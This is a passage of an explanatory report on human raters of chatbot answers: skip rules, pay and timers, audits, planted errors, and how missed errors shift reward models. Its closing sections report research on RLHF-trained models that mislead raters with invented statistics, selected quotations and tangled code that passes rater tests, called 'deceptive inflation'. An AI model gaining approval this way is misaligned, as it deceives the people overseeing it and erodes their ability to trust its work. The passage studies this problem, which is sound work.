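The same project also compared WebGPT's answers with popular Reddit answers. For this test, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, hired new raters, gave them minimal instructions and told them not to follow links in the Reddit answers. WebGPT won 69% of these comparisons. It won 56% against answers that people had written with the same browsing tool, when raters had references and the full instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% more meaningful, partly because accuracy is hard to judge without references, even with a search engine.

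### When Gemini's raters could no longer skip

In December 2024, the technology site TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. They worked for the Hitachi-owned outsourcing company GlobalLogic and rated answers for truthfulness, among other qualities. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* explains that, under the old rule, a contractor with no scientific background could skip a specialised question about cardiology.

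The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they could now skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

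In Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give feedback on style and format. She said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well the systems work. Google also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would assess only what they understood.

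Google has a point about partial ratings, since someone who knows nothing about cardiology can still see that an answer is badly organised or ignores half the question. But if Google uses the accuracy score without reading the rater's note, an answer that nobody could check may count as accurate. If it reads the note and leaves accuracy blank, it loses only the expert's opinion.

*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google uses about 16,000 contract raters for its search engine. A single score doesn't change a page's position in search results, but together the scores help test and train the ranking system. Google's statement about Gemini doesn't make clear whether it used the Gemini ratings in a similar way.

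None of this coverage includes a count of missed errors before and after the change, so any harm to accuracy is an inference. NVIDIA made a different choice with its skip rule for medical and legal questions.

All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT agreed that the instructions made their task clear. However, the Communications Workers of America lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems US data workers face. The OpenAI raters may not be typical, since they worked closely with the researchers and took the survey voluntarily.

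### Asking about accuracy separately

A separate accuracy question lets raters report errors they would otherwise leave out of an overall score, but it doesn't help them find those errors. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers seem to have missed major errors even when they rated accuracy on its own.

The order of the questions might also matter, because first impressions can influence specific judgments. The InstructGPT form put the overall score above the specific questions. NVIDIA's raters scored correctness before overall helpfulness, which seems safer, although they had probably already read both answers and formed an impression. A developer could easily measure the effect by giving half its raters one order and half the other, with the same answers and time limit.

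The examples in a guideline may also affect which errors raters notice. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well people and models find cultural and linguistic errors, examined this effect with an LLM judge. After seeing sample paragraphs whose only errors were surface mistakes, such as bad grammar or false facts about a country, the judge found fewer errors in four of five subtler categories. Definitions and examples of every category raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. Human raters may react differently, but a guideline that illustrates "inaccurate" only with wrong dates could make them less likely to notice a missing warning.

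### Marking the exact passage

If raters highlight the words that are wrong, someone else can check the report quickly. But two people reading the same text often highlight different words.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to check 496 short hotel advertisements that a language model had condensed from hotel descriptions. The workers marked anything incorrect, misleading or absent from the description, and two people judged each advertisement. When the descriptions were short, only about one mark in ten matched the other person's in both position and type of error. With longer descriptions, about one in five did. Counting any overlap, whatever the error type, raised the share to nearly three in ten for short descriptions and a little over a third for long ones.

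Experts from the travel company that ran the study checked 60 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors and found no error in 32. They didn't check unmarked passages, so their figures don't show how many errors both crowdworkers missed.

The attention checks suggest that the crowdworkers missed errors too. Only 24% passed both checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai with views of the Hudson River. In an earlier study of similar texts, where people only chose a category for the whole text, roughly two thirds passed a single check. At that rate, about 45% should have passed both. The extra work of marking passages may explain part of the difference, although the texts and the people also differed.

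Schmidtová and colleagues encouraged crowdworkers to search the description with Ctrl+F, ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing the checks. Even so, they concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgments. A developer could still have better-trained raters mark passages, or have a second person confirm each mark.

### Confirming errors that a model suggests

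*JuICE* used this second step and added suggestions from models. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh to examine 1,050 model-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. An outsider would not notice some of the errors. For example, one story described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits.

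Two people independently marked errors in each response, highlighting passages and explaining what was wrong. Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. Each person then judged the errors marked by the other person and by both models. An error entered the final dataset only if every person who judged it confirmed it.

| Who marked the errors | Average marks per response | Share that human validators accepted |
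|---|---|---|
| People | 2.3 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.3 | 90% |

The acceptance rates are averages over the seven combinations of country and language, weighted by the number of marks. The final dataset has 7.1 errors per response. Even if the 2.3 marks are per person, the two people together had found at most about half of those errors before they saw the models' suggestions. If 2.3 is the total for both, they had found about a quarter. People evidently accept many suggested errors that they don't spot themselves.

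A validator's acceptance of a suggestion does not prove that the error is real, because a fluent explanation may persuade the validator too easily, just as crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment moved toward a model's suggested themes. Validators may also have accepted more of the models' marks than people's because people marked more problems of tone, context and meaning, on which two native speakers can reasonably differ. A developer could test whether validators agree too easily by mixing in suggestions that mark correct passages as errors and counting how many they accept.

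Models' suggestions also miss many errors. The best model tested as a judge found only 48% of the errors that people had marked. When a response left out essential cultural context, the strongest judges caught only 19% to 31% of the omissions. If people see the suggestions before reading the response themselves, they may stop looking for other errors. In *JuICE*, people made their own marks first, so the data kept the errors that models missed.

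### Checking an answer claim by claim

Splitting an answer into separate claims prevents a rater from approving ten statements based on two of them. In *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) automated this process with a language model that divides an answer into individual facts and searches Google for each. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the automated verdict correct in 76.

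If those 100 cases are typical, the humans were wrong about at least a fifth of the facts, even though someone had already split the answers into separate facts for them. This may be partly because they worked from Wikipedia, while the researchers who settled the disagreements used the whole web. A guideline that limits raters to one source can lead even careful, skilled raters to flag true claims as errors because that source doesn't mention them.

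Claim-by-claim checking works best for statements that a source can confirm. *JuICE* compared the errors this method found with the errors people had marked in the same responses. The method's F1 score was 0.20 with evidence from Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are correct, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Many of the errors depended on context. For example, one response described black garlic in chocolate truffles at modern Korean bakeries, which Korean annotators found unnatural.

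Checking claims one at a time won't reveal an omission or a contradiction between two claims. Raters who use this method therefore also need to check the whole answer, at least for whether the conclusion follows and whether anything important is missing.

### "I could not verify this"

Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, and raters have time to check only 50 claims and find 5 errors. If the rating form has a "could not verify" box, the developer can see that 5 of the 50 checked claims were wrong and estimate about 10 errors in all, whereas without the box 95 of the 100 claims appear correct.

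The estimate depends on the unchecked claims being similar to the checked ones, and raters will probably leave the hardest claims until last. They may also tick the box without checking so they can finish sooner. A developer could reduce both problems by choosing which claims raters check and asking them to record what they searched for.

The wording of the option matters because failing to find a detail doesn't show that it is missing. Schmidtová and colleagues had a category for information missing from the hotel description but none for information the rater had failed to find. They suspect that crowdworkers marked details as errors when they couldn't find them quickly. A separate option for failed searches might have led raters to report uncertainty instead of a false error in some of these cases.

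### Experts or crowds

The best-known case for expert error marking is a machine translation study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators who could see the whole document marked and classified errors in the output of leading translation systems. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' scores. In particular, the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine translations.

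That comparison changed both the raters and the instructions, so it can't show how much each contributed. Crowdworkers might do better with a detailed error form than with a single scale, but the hotel study suggests that the form alone is not enough. Wu and Aji's results suggest that the choice of raters matters, since their experts penalised major factual errors far more than crowdworkers did when both groups compared answers.

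Subject expertise probably matters most for catching omissions. It may matter less for mistakes such as a wrong date, which an expert who trusts memory can miss as easily as anyone else.

### What stricter instructions cost in minutes

Most of these changes take time. The table estimates how much time they take for one answer with ten checkable claims, assuming about 75 seconds to find a passage and 14 seconds to judge one, as in *PolQA*.

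| Change | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| Tick box for false statements, with no required checking | A few seconds |
| "Could not verify" box beside each claim | Under 1 minute |
| Second person judges eight suggested errors | About 2 minutes, plus reading the answer |
| Rater checks every claim against a supplied passage | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Rater finds a source for every claim | 12 to 13 minutes |
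| Second rater repeats the whole task | The full time again |

The time for the "could not verify" boxes is based on about five seconds each. All the figures are rough, and the ones based on 14 seconds may be too low. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800, including pilots, at a base rate of £8 an hour, with a bonus for the minority who passed the attention checks. That would have paid for at most about four minutes per advertisement, including time to read the hotel description and mark the errors. Experts don't necessarily take longer, but by Mercor's figures, licensed professionals earn at least three times as much an hour as people doing simple tasks.

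If the time limit stays the same, a stricter guideline can change which errors raters miss without reducing how many they miss. Suppose a rater spends five minutes checking facts and five checking reasoning, and let *k* in the search model be 0.1 times the minutes spent on each kind of error. The rater finds 39% of the errors of each kind. A new rule then requires a source for every date and name, which takes eight of the ten minutes and leaves two for reasoning. The rater now finds 55% of the factual errors but only 18% of the reasoning errors. If the two kinds are equally common, the share of all errors found falls slightly, from 39% to 37%, although a developer who counted only wrong dates would see a clear improvement.

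A developer who can't pay for more time could ask raters to check three randomly chosen claims in each answer properly, which takes about four minutes at the *PolQA* speed. Over 500 answers, that gives 1,500 checked claims. If 5% of them are false, the margin of error is roughly one percentage point, or somewhat more if false claims cluster in the same answers. This is precise enough to compare two models whose error rates differ by several points. It is much less useful for training on individual answers, because seven in every ten claims remain unchecked.

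## How pay, timers and audits reward fast approval

Checking every claim in an answer can take more than twelve minutes, and under several common pay schemes the rater bears the cost of that time. Raters then earn more per hour by quickly approving a wrong answer than by finding the error, unless someone checks the ratings afterwards.

### What a slow rating earns

Suppose a task has a time budget of 10 minutes at $15 an hour, and a careful rater needs 15 minutes.

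| Pay scheme | Earned in 10 minutes | Earned in 15 minutes | Hourly rate for the careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, no target time | $2.50 | $3.75 | $15 |
| Hourly pay, vendor warns or removes slow raters | $2.50 | $3.75 | $15, while the job lasts |
| Fixed fee per task | $2.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Hourly pay that stops at the target time | $2.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Task expires at the time limit | $2.50 | $0 | $0 |

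Hosking and colleagues paid their crowdworkers a fixed fee per pair of answers. In interviews for the Communications Workers of America report, a worker at the vendor Telus said pay was capped at the time allotted for a task. A three-hour video might have a five-minute allowance, and a worker who spent ten minutes reviewing it would be paid for five. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said anyone who exceeded a one-hour limit lost the task and the whole hour's pay. Under that rule, a rater with five minutes left and three claims unchecked risks losing an hour's pay by opening another source.

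Workers can also lose money after they submit work. Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier's terms let the company hold payments while it investigates a task and withhold some or all of a worker's earnings if it finds a violation. Bonuses don't necessarily reward accuracy. Alba (2023) reports in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that workers at Appen, which supplied raters to Google, received emails offering bonuses for longer hours.

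In the union's survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. Only 14% thought their employer had made the standards for keeping the job completely clear. A rater who doesn't know what triggers a suspension can see the timer on every task but usually gets no count of missed errors, so staying under the time is the safer guess.

Some projects instead reward finding errors. The former Outlier worker also had tasks that paid only if the AI failed within two hours. A mathematician who rates for Outlier told La Nación in *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* that at least one of the two answers in a task often has to contain an error. Such rules give raters a reason to search hard, but also to call a doubtful step an error when time is running out, so raters could miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

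### What workers report about the clock

In the union's survey, 69% of workers, or about 110 people, had an AET. More than half of them found it too short, which is at least a third of the whole sample. More than 60% had skipped or escalated tasks because of the AET, and 33% did so every week. Skipping protects the data if the task goes to someone with more time, but Google has restricted skipping for Gemini's raters.

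TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* can't show how common these problems are among all raters. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. A union helped produce the survey, and the organisers told respondents on the form that one aim was to support organisations that build worker power. The sample also included content moderators and writers. The median pay of $15 an hour therefore applies only to the workers surveyed.

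In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the time limit for one rater of Google's Gemini had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, for answers of about 500 words. If she takes two minutes to read an answer and a minute and a half to check each claim, she could check about 18 claims before the change and 8 after it. Google responded, as it had about the skip rule, that the ratings do not directly affect its models.

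Internal documents cited in Alba's report on Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, showed deadlines as short as three minutes. Some contractors earned as little as $14 an hour. Their instructions were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and they did not need to do a rigorous fact check to rate helpfulness. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen handled performance reviews. It also said some of the workers who were worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation. Three minutes may be enough to rate those, but according to the documents, raters were also asked to make sure answers contained no inaccurate information.

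More recent accounts suggest that limits often tighten during a project. A communications specialist told bianet that her client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns. The project's workforce tripled, and her paid hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks. Infobae reports that the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

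The same article summarises an essay in Rest of World by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, who interviewed platform workers, mostly in Venezuela, over six years. He argues that platforms now recruit doctors and lawyers but still control pay and conditions much as they did for people who labelled images. Technology companies, as well as the vendor, may set the pace. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, cites researchers at the Dutch non-profit SOMO, who say that these companies can influence conditions by cutting costs and demanding tight deadlines.

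These accounts come from several vendors over at least three years, so they are hard to attribute to one bad manager. They are evidence of time pressure, but they don't measure how often raters miss errors. A vendor that halves a timer partway through a project could measure the effect by giving raters comparable answers with known errors before and after the change. None of these reports includes such a comparison.

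### The price of five extra minutes

In the search model for time limits, a rater has a 39% chance of finding a typical error in 10 minutes and a 53% chance in 15. If the extra five minutes are unpaid, a rater who earns $15 an hour loses $1.25 by taking them.

Suppose the vendor audits 5% of tasks and fines raters for any error they missed. When an answer contains an error, the extra checking raises the chance of finding it by about 13.4 percentage points. Because only 5% of tasks are audited, this lowers the chance of a fine by only about 0.67 points. Checking therefore pays only if the fine for one missed error is more than $1.25 ÷ 0.0067, or about $186, which is over twelve hours' wages on a task that pays $2.50.

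The rater doesn't know in advance which answers contain errors, and the required fine rises as errors become rarer. In general, it has to exceed

unpaid cost ÷ (share of tasks audited × share of answers with an error × rise in detection).

| Share of tasks audited | Every answer has an error | One answer in five | One answer in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $186 | $932 | $3,727 |
| 20% | $47 | $233 | $932 |
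| 100% | $9 | $47 | $186 |

As models improve, then, a fixed audit gives raters less and less financial reason to check.

Removal is a more realistic penalty than a fine. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, a rater who spends four weeks finding other work loses $1,740. If a single miss led to removal, that loss would be enough to make checking financially worthwhile with a 5% audit rate and one flawed answer in five. But a rater who takes 15 minutes still misses 47% of typical errors, compared with 61% for one who takes 10, so a vendor with this rule would soon lose its careful raters too. If the vendor waits for several misses instead, each miss adds less to the expected penalty.

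The threat of removal also discourages checking when vendors use it to enforce speed. Software can time every task, but only an audit can reveal a missed error. A rater who takes 15 minutes per task goes over the limit every time, while one who takes 10 is rarely caught missing an error.

Raters don't always do what the pay rewards. Workers in the union's interviews took pride in getting the answers right, and some raters presumably check even though they earn less for it. Those raters may be the first to leave.

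### Experiments on pay and quality

Raising the pay rate alone may not make raters more accurate. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk different amounts to put traffic photographs in chronological order. Better-paid workers did more of the tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care.

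The way Mason and Watts paid people made more difference than the amount. In their second experiment, which used word puzzles, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. A developer could try something similar by paying raters for each fully checked answer. But a rater can tick "checked" beside a claim without opening a source, whereas anyone can see which words are missing from a puzzle.

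Bonuses for good work can help when extra effort improves the result. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that bonuses improved some tasks, such as proofreading, but not others. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, while the exact standard they had to reach mattered less. Looking up a date is like proofreading, since more effort usually finds the mistake. A bonus won't help a rater notice that a drug warning is missing if they have never heard of it, and it won't give them more time to check if the task expires after five minutes.

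Ho and colleagues also found that workers saw ordinary pay as partly dependent on quality, because they expected requesters to reject very poor work. A vendor may therefore get some of the benefit of a bonus without offering one, provided raters believe it checks for missed errors. If they believe it mainly checks how fast they work, the expectation that pay is conditional will make them hurry.

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2015) proposes a payment rule that rewards workers for admitting uncertainty. Workers may skip any question, and their pay depends on a few test questions hidden among the rest. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies the bonus, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

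Suppose a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and skipping leaves it unchanged. A rater who is right with probability *p* can expect answering to multiply the bonus by 1.25*p*, so answering is better than skipping only if *p* is above 0.8. By changing the multiplier, the developer can choose how sure raters should be before they give a verdict. Shah and Zhou proved that, under their assumptions, no other rule encourages honest skipping while paying nothing to someone who gets every attempted test question wrong. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, the rule reduced errors without raising the cost.

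Under this rule, a rater who ran out of time could admit it by ticking a "could not verify" box and keep the bonus. The rule would help less with false claims that sound right, because a rater who is 95% sure will answer anyway. The risk of losing everything over one mistake could also lead cautious raters to skip answers they could have judged.

These experiments used short tasks and predate today's chatbots, so we can't tell from them how large a bonus would persuade someone to check a 500-word answer.

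### Scoring raters by agreement

When there is no gold label, a vendor can score raters by how often they agree with one another. This costs little and catches people who click at random, but it can also penalise the one rater who finds a difficult error.

Suppose three raters spend 10 minutes each on an answer, and the vendor counts a verdict as correct if it matches the majority. One of them has found an error and must decide whether to report it. The search model gives these chances of matching the majority:

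| Type of error | Chance that each other rater finds it | Match if the finder reports it | Match if the finder approves anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring (*k* = 0.5) | 99% | Almost 100% | 1% |
| Typical (*k* = 0.05) | 39% | 63% | 85% |
| Well hidden (*k* = 0.01) | 10% | 18% | 99% |

Scoring raters on agreement rewards the right verdict when an error is glaring, but a rater who finds either of the other two errors scores better by not reporting it. Raters who learn this may start approving answers they doubt, which makes the next person who reports an error even more likely to be outvoted.

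Something similar can happen when one person reviews another's work. The former Outlier worker, a business specialist, told the union's interviewers that a reviewer without that background had marked their work down. Instead of handling an appeal, managers advised the worker to submit more good work to raise their average. The reviewer may have been right, but raters who get this advice learn that disputing a verdict takes time and may earn them nothing.

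Accuracy targets can also reward approval when errors are rare. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training. The union's report doesn't explain how the vendor calculated this. If it simply counted correct verdicts, and 3 answers in 100 were wrong, a rater could score 97% by approving everything and missing every error.

### Testing raters with planted errors

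A developer can measure the miss rate directly by planting errors. The developer takes an answer that untimed experts have confirmed is correct, changes one fact or reasoning step, and mixes the altered answer in with the normal work. The developer also mixes in unaltered correct answers to measure the false alarm rate, since without them a rater could pass by rejecting everything.

Planting errors also makes an audit more efficient. When one answer in five is wrong, auditing a random 5% of tasks tests whether raters catch errors in only 1% of their work. If the audited 5% all contain planted errors, the fine needed to make checking financially worthwhile falls from $932 to $186.

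*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu et al., 2025) examines how to choose test questions for preference raters. It models a company that pays a bonus when a rater does well enough on a limited sample of questions. The theory implies that test questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In the experiments, questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, which tell people to give a particular response.

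Obvious errors would satisfy the first condition but make hurried raters look reliable. Subtle errors avoid this. The developer knows for certain that the bridge opened in 1932 and that the altered answer says 1934, but a rater has to look up the date to catch the error. A useful set would include several kinds of errors, some in confidently worded sentences and some near the end of long answers.

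Planted errors can still differ from natural ones. A changed date may contradict another sentence, while a model that invents a date may keep the rest of the answer consistent with it. Using real mistakes that experts have already found would help, although that leaves out mistakes the experts missed. Raters may also recognise test items or warn each other about them. The developer also has to remove the altered answers before training. Otherwise, when a rater misses a planted error, the model will learn that the false version is good.

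Testing one rater takes a long time. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a rater sees 20 of them in 400 tasks, which take about 67 hours at 10 minutes each. If the rater misses 8 of the 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, which is weak evidence for dismissing anyone. Across 100 raters, the same test gives 2,000 verdicts and a margin of error of roughly two percentage points, or somewhat more because each rater's verdicts resemble one another. A vendor could use these pooled figures to compare time limits and give raters more time where the miss rate is high.

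### Hourly pay without a fixed price per rating

In an early RLHF project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), OpenAI paid contractors by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they compared. An earlier project had produced summaries that raters liked but researchers considered poor, so the team also trained the new raters, answered their questions and gave them regular feedback. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

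Hourly pay may have contributed to that, but the team changed too many things at once to tell. Agreement on which summary is better also doesn't measure how often raters miss errors. Speed still mattered, since the team set minimums for both speed and agreement when deciding which trainees to keep. Raters also had the original post in front of them, so they didn't have to search for sources.

Under an hourly wage, the developer pays for extra checking. Five more minutes at $15 an hour cost $1.25 and raise detection by 13.4 percentage points. Each additional error found therefore costs about $9 if every answer contains an error, or about $47 if one in five does. To get the same checking through 5% random audits from raters who aren't paid for the extra minutes, the developer would have to threaten fines of $186 in the first case or $932 in the second. Paying for the minutes doesn't guarantee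 that raters use them to check, so some auditing would still be necessary, but the fines would no longer have to outweigh a loss of pay.

### Higher rates with the same timer

Expert rates can be many times higher than the survey's median. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* lists advertised rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys and $170 for some physicists. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 for doctors in the United States but no more than $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

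Raters may earn less than the advertised rate when they check work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend's mathematics work on Outlier, which was advertised at $50 an hour. Half of the tasks were reviews of other people's prompts and answers, and these paid $25. If the rates reflect the platform's priorities, it valued catching mistakes half as much as writing new problems.

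A higher rate doesn't change the incentive if overruns remain unpaid. At $180 an hour, five unpaid minutes cost the rater $15 instead of $1.25, and the fine needed to make checking worthwhile rises from $186 to about $2,240. Both fines equal roughly twelve and a half hours' pay. But experts who earn less elsewhere do lose more income if they are removed from a job with a high rate. That could encourage them to check carefully or to keep within the time limit, depending on which failure they expect to get them removed.

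Monitoring expensive workers more closely doesn't ensure that they check the work carefully. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman said that contractors must install time-tracking software to show that they aren't cutting corners, and that the company had caught some using AI to rate AI outputs. Time records can show that someone worked for ten minutes, but not whether they tested the argument or only reread it.

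Suppose a specialist finds errors twice as fast as a non-specialist, so that *k* is 0.1 instead of 0.05. The specialist catches 63% of errors in 10 minutes, and the non-specialist needs 20 minutes to do as well. The specialist's rating costs $30 at $180 an hour, and the non-specialist's costs $5 at $15 an hour. For errors that a non-specialist could find, it is much cheaper to pay for the extra ten minutes. The specialist's knowledge is worth the extra money for omissions that only an expert would notice, provided the timer leaves enough time to notice them.

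## What models learn from ratings that miss errors

When a rater approves a wrong answer, the mistake can distort the scores of many other answers, because a reward model learns from the ratings. If raters miss enough errors and like the style of the answers that contain them, the reward model can learn to score wrong answers above right ones.

### When the wrong answer scores higher

Take a question with two answers, one cautious and right, the other confident and wrong. Suppose raters give a bonus *b* for confident style and subtract a penalty *c* for an error. They can subtract the penalty only if they notice the error, which happens with probability *d*. If the cautious answer scores 0, the confident one scores *b* − *dc* on average, so the wrong answer wins when

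*d* × *c* < *b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 2 and the bonus is 1. In the search model, raters with 15 minutes find 53% of typical errors, so the wrong answer scores 1 − 2 × 0.53 = −0.06 and narrowly loses. Raters with 10 minutes find 39%, so it scores 1 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.22 and wins. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the shorter time alone changes the result.

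Without the bonus for style, the right answer would get the higher average rating at any detection rate above zero. Missed errors would weaken the evidence for it, but a developer could compensate by collecting more ratings. The bonus can give the wrong answer the higher average, and then more ratings of the same kind only make the reward model more likely to score that answer higher.

Real reward models learn from choices between answers. As Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, training typically adjusts the scores to minimise

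−log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected),

averaged over all comparisons, where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gap between the two scores. In the example, a rater who notices the error still picks the wrong answer with probability σ(1 − 2), or 27%, and a rater who misses it does so with probability σ(1), or 73%. At 53% detection, the wrong answer therefore wins 49% of comparisons, and at 39% it wins 55%. The fitted gap between the wrong answer's score and the right one's moves from −0.06 to 0.20.

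Training can turn that small change into a large one. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and *β* is the strength of that penalty. If training runs until it reaches the ideal balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by e^(gap/*β*). Suppose *β* is 0.1 and the model starts by giving each answer half the time. It ends up giving the wrong answer a little over a third of the time if raters find 53% of errors, and almost nine times in ten if they find 39%. Actual training rarely gets that far, and a reward model scores kinds of answers rather than one pair, so these figures show only how strongly training can amplify a slight preference.

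A stricter guideline can raise the penalty only for errors that raters notice. Even if raters rejected the wrong answer every time they noticed its error, it would still win 73% of the comparisons in which they missed it. It would therefore win most comparisons overall if raters noticed fewer than about 32% of errors. In the search model, raters with five minutes find 22% of typical errors, so no penalty would be high enough to make the wrong answer lose most of their comparisons.

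### More approval without more right answers

When raters approve or reject each answer, the total number of approvals depends on their mistakes as well as on the model's:

approvals = right answers + missed errors − false alarms.

Here are two invented models that each give 100 answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Missed errors | 5 | 25 |
| False alarms | 10 | 2 |
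| Approvals | 75 | 83 |

Model A is right more often, but training for approval would favour model B.

Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. If the behaviour that looks best to these raters is not actually the best possible, they must overestimate it more than they overestimate the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. For answers that are simply right or wrong, overestimating means missing errors and underestimating means raising false alarms.

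Reducing false alarms can be an improvement, as when an answer shows its working and so helps raters see that it is right. Reducing them becomes a problem when a model gives up accuracy to look good. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a system gains approval because raters overestimate it more. The term doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive anyone, since training can produce the behaviour just by rewarding it.

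The proof assumes raters who are ideal in every other way, with consistent values and enough skill to judge whatever they see. It does not cover time limits, which are left for later work. But a rater who has no time to open a source knows as little about its contents as one who has no access to it, so the argument probably applies to both, although extra time would help only the first.

Lang and colleagues also explore whether a developer could fix the problem by modelling what raters believe when they see only part of what they are judging. In a rating project, a developer might do a simple version of this by recording which claims raters checked, so that unchecked claims aren't treated as correct.

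### Raters' verdicts before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether people miss more of a model's errors after RLHF. They gave people limited time to judge work that models produced before and after this training, on two tasks with known right answers.

The first task used questions about stories and articles from *QuALITY*, each with two answer options. A small model, Llama 2 7B, picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the full text, about 5,000 tokens, shown beside it. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other.

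In the second task, another small model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of difficult programming exercises. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. A fully confident verdict earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped those who agreed blindly with the model, cheated or were very careless. The remaining raters were therefore more carefully selected and had more reason to be accurate than many people who rate for a living.

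The training rewards came from three sources, which the table lists with the results.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | Verdicts of judges with no time limit | Votes of Chatbot Arena visitors | Two simple tests per program |
| Miss rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Miss rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
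| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues compared miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, the miss rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Raters also approved more answers overall, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, although the models had barely become more accurate.

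Unless chance played a large part, raters must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. The reading model was right about half the time, so a rater who approved everything would have been wrong about half the time. In the first column, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time.

Raters also didn't put in less effort after RLHF. Readers used the full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. However, nobody judged the same answers without a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors raters missed because of it. With ten minutes, readers might have caught more errors, or they might still have believed the arguments.

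The raters' written comments help explain what changed. Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by starting to argue for one option and ending up supporting the other. After training, it argued more consistently and backed its arguments with invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on their own tests. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout made the mistake easy to find.

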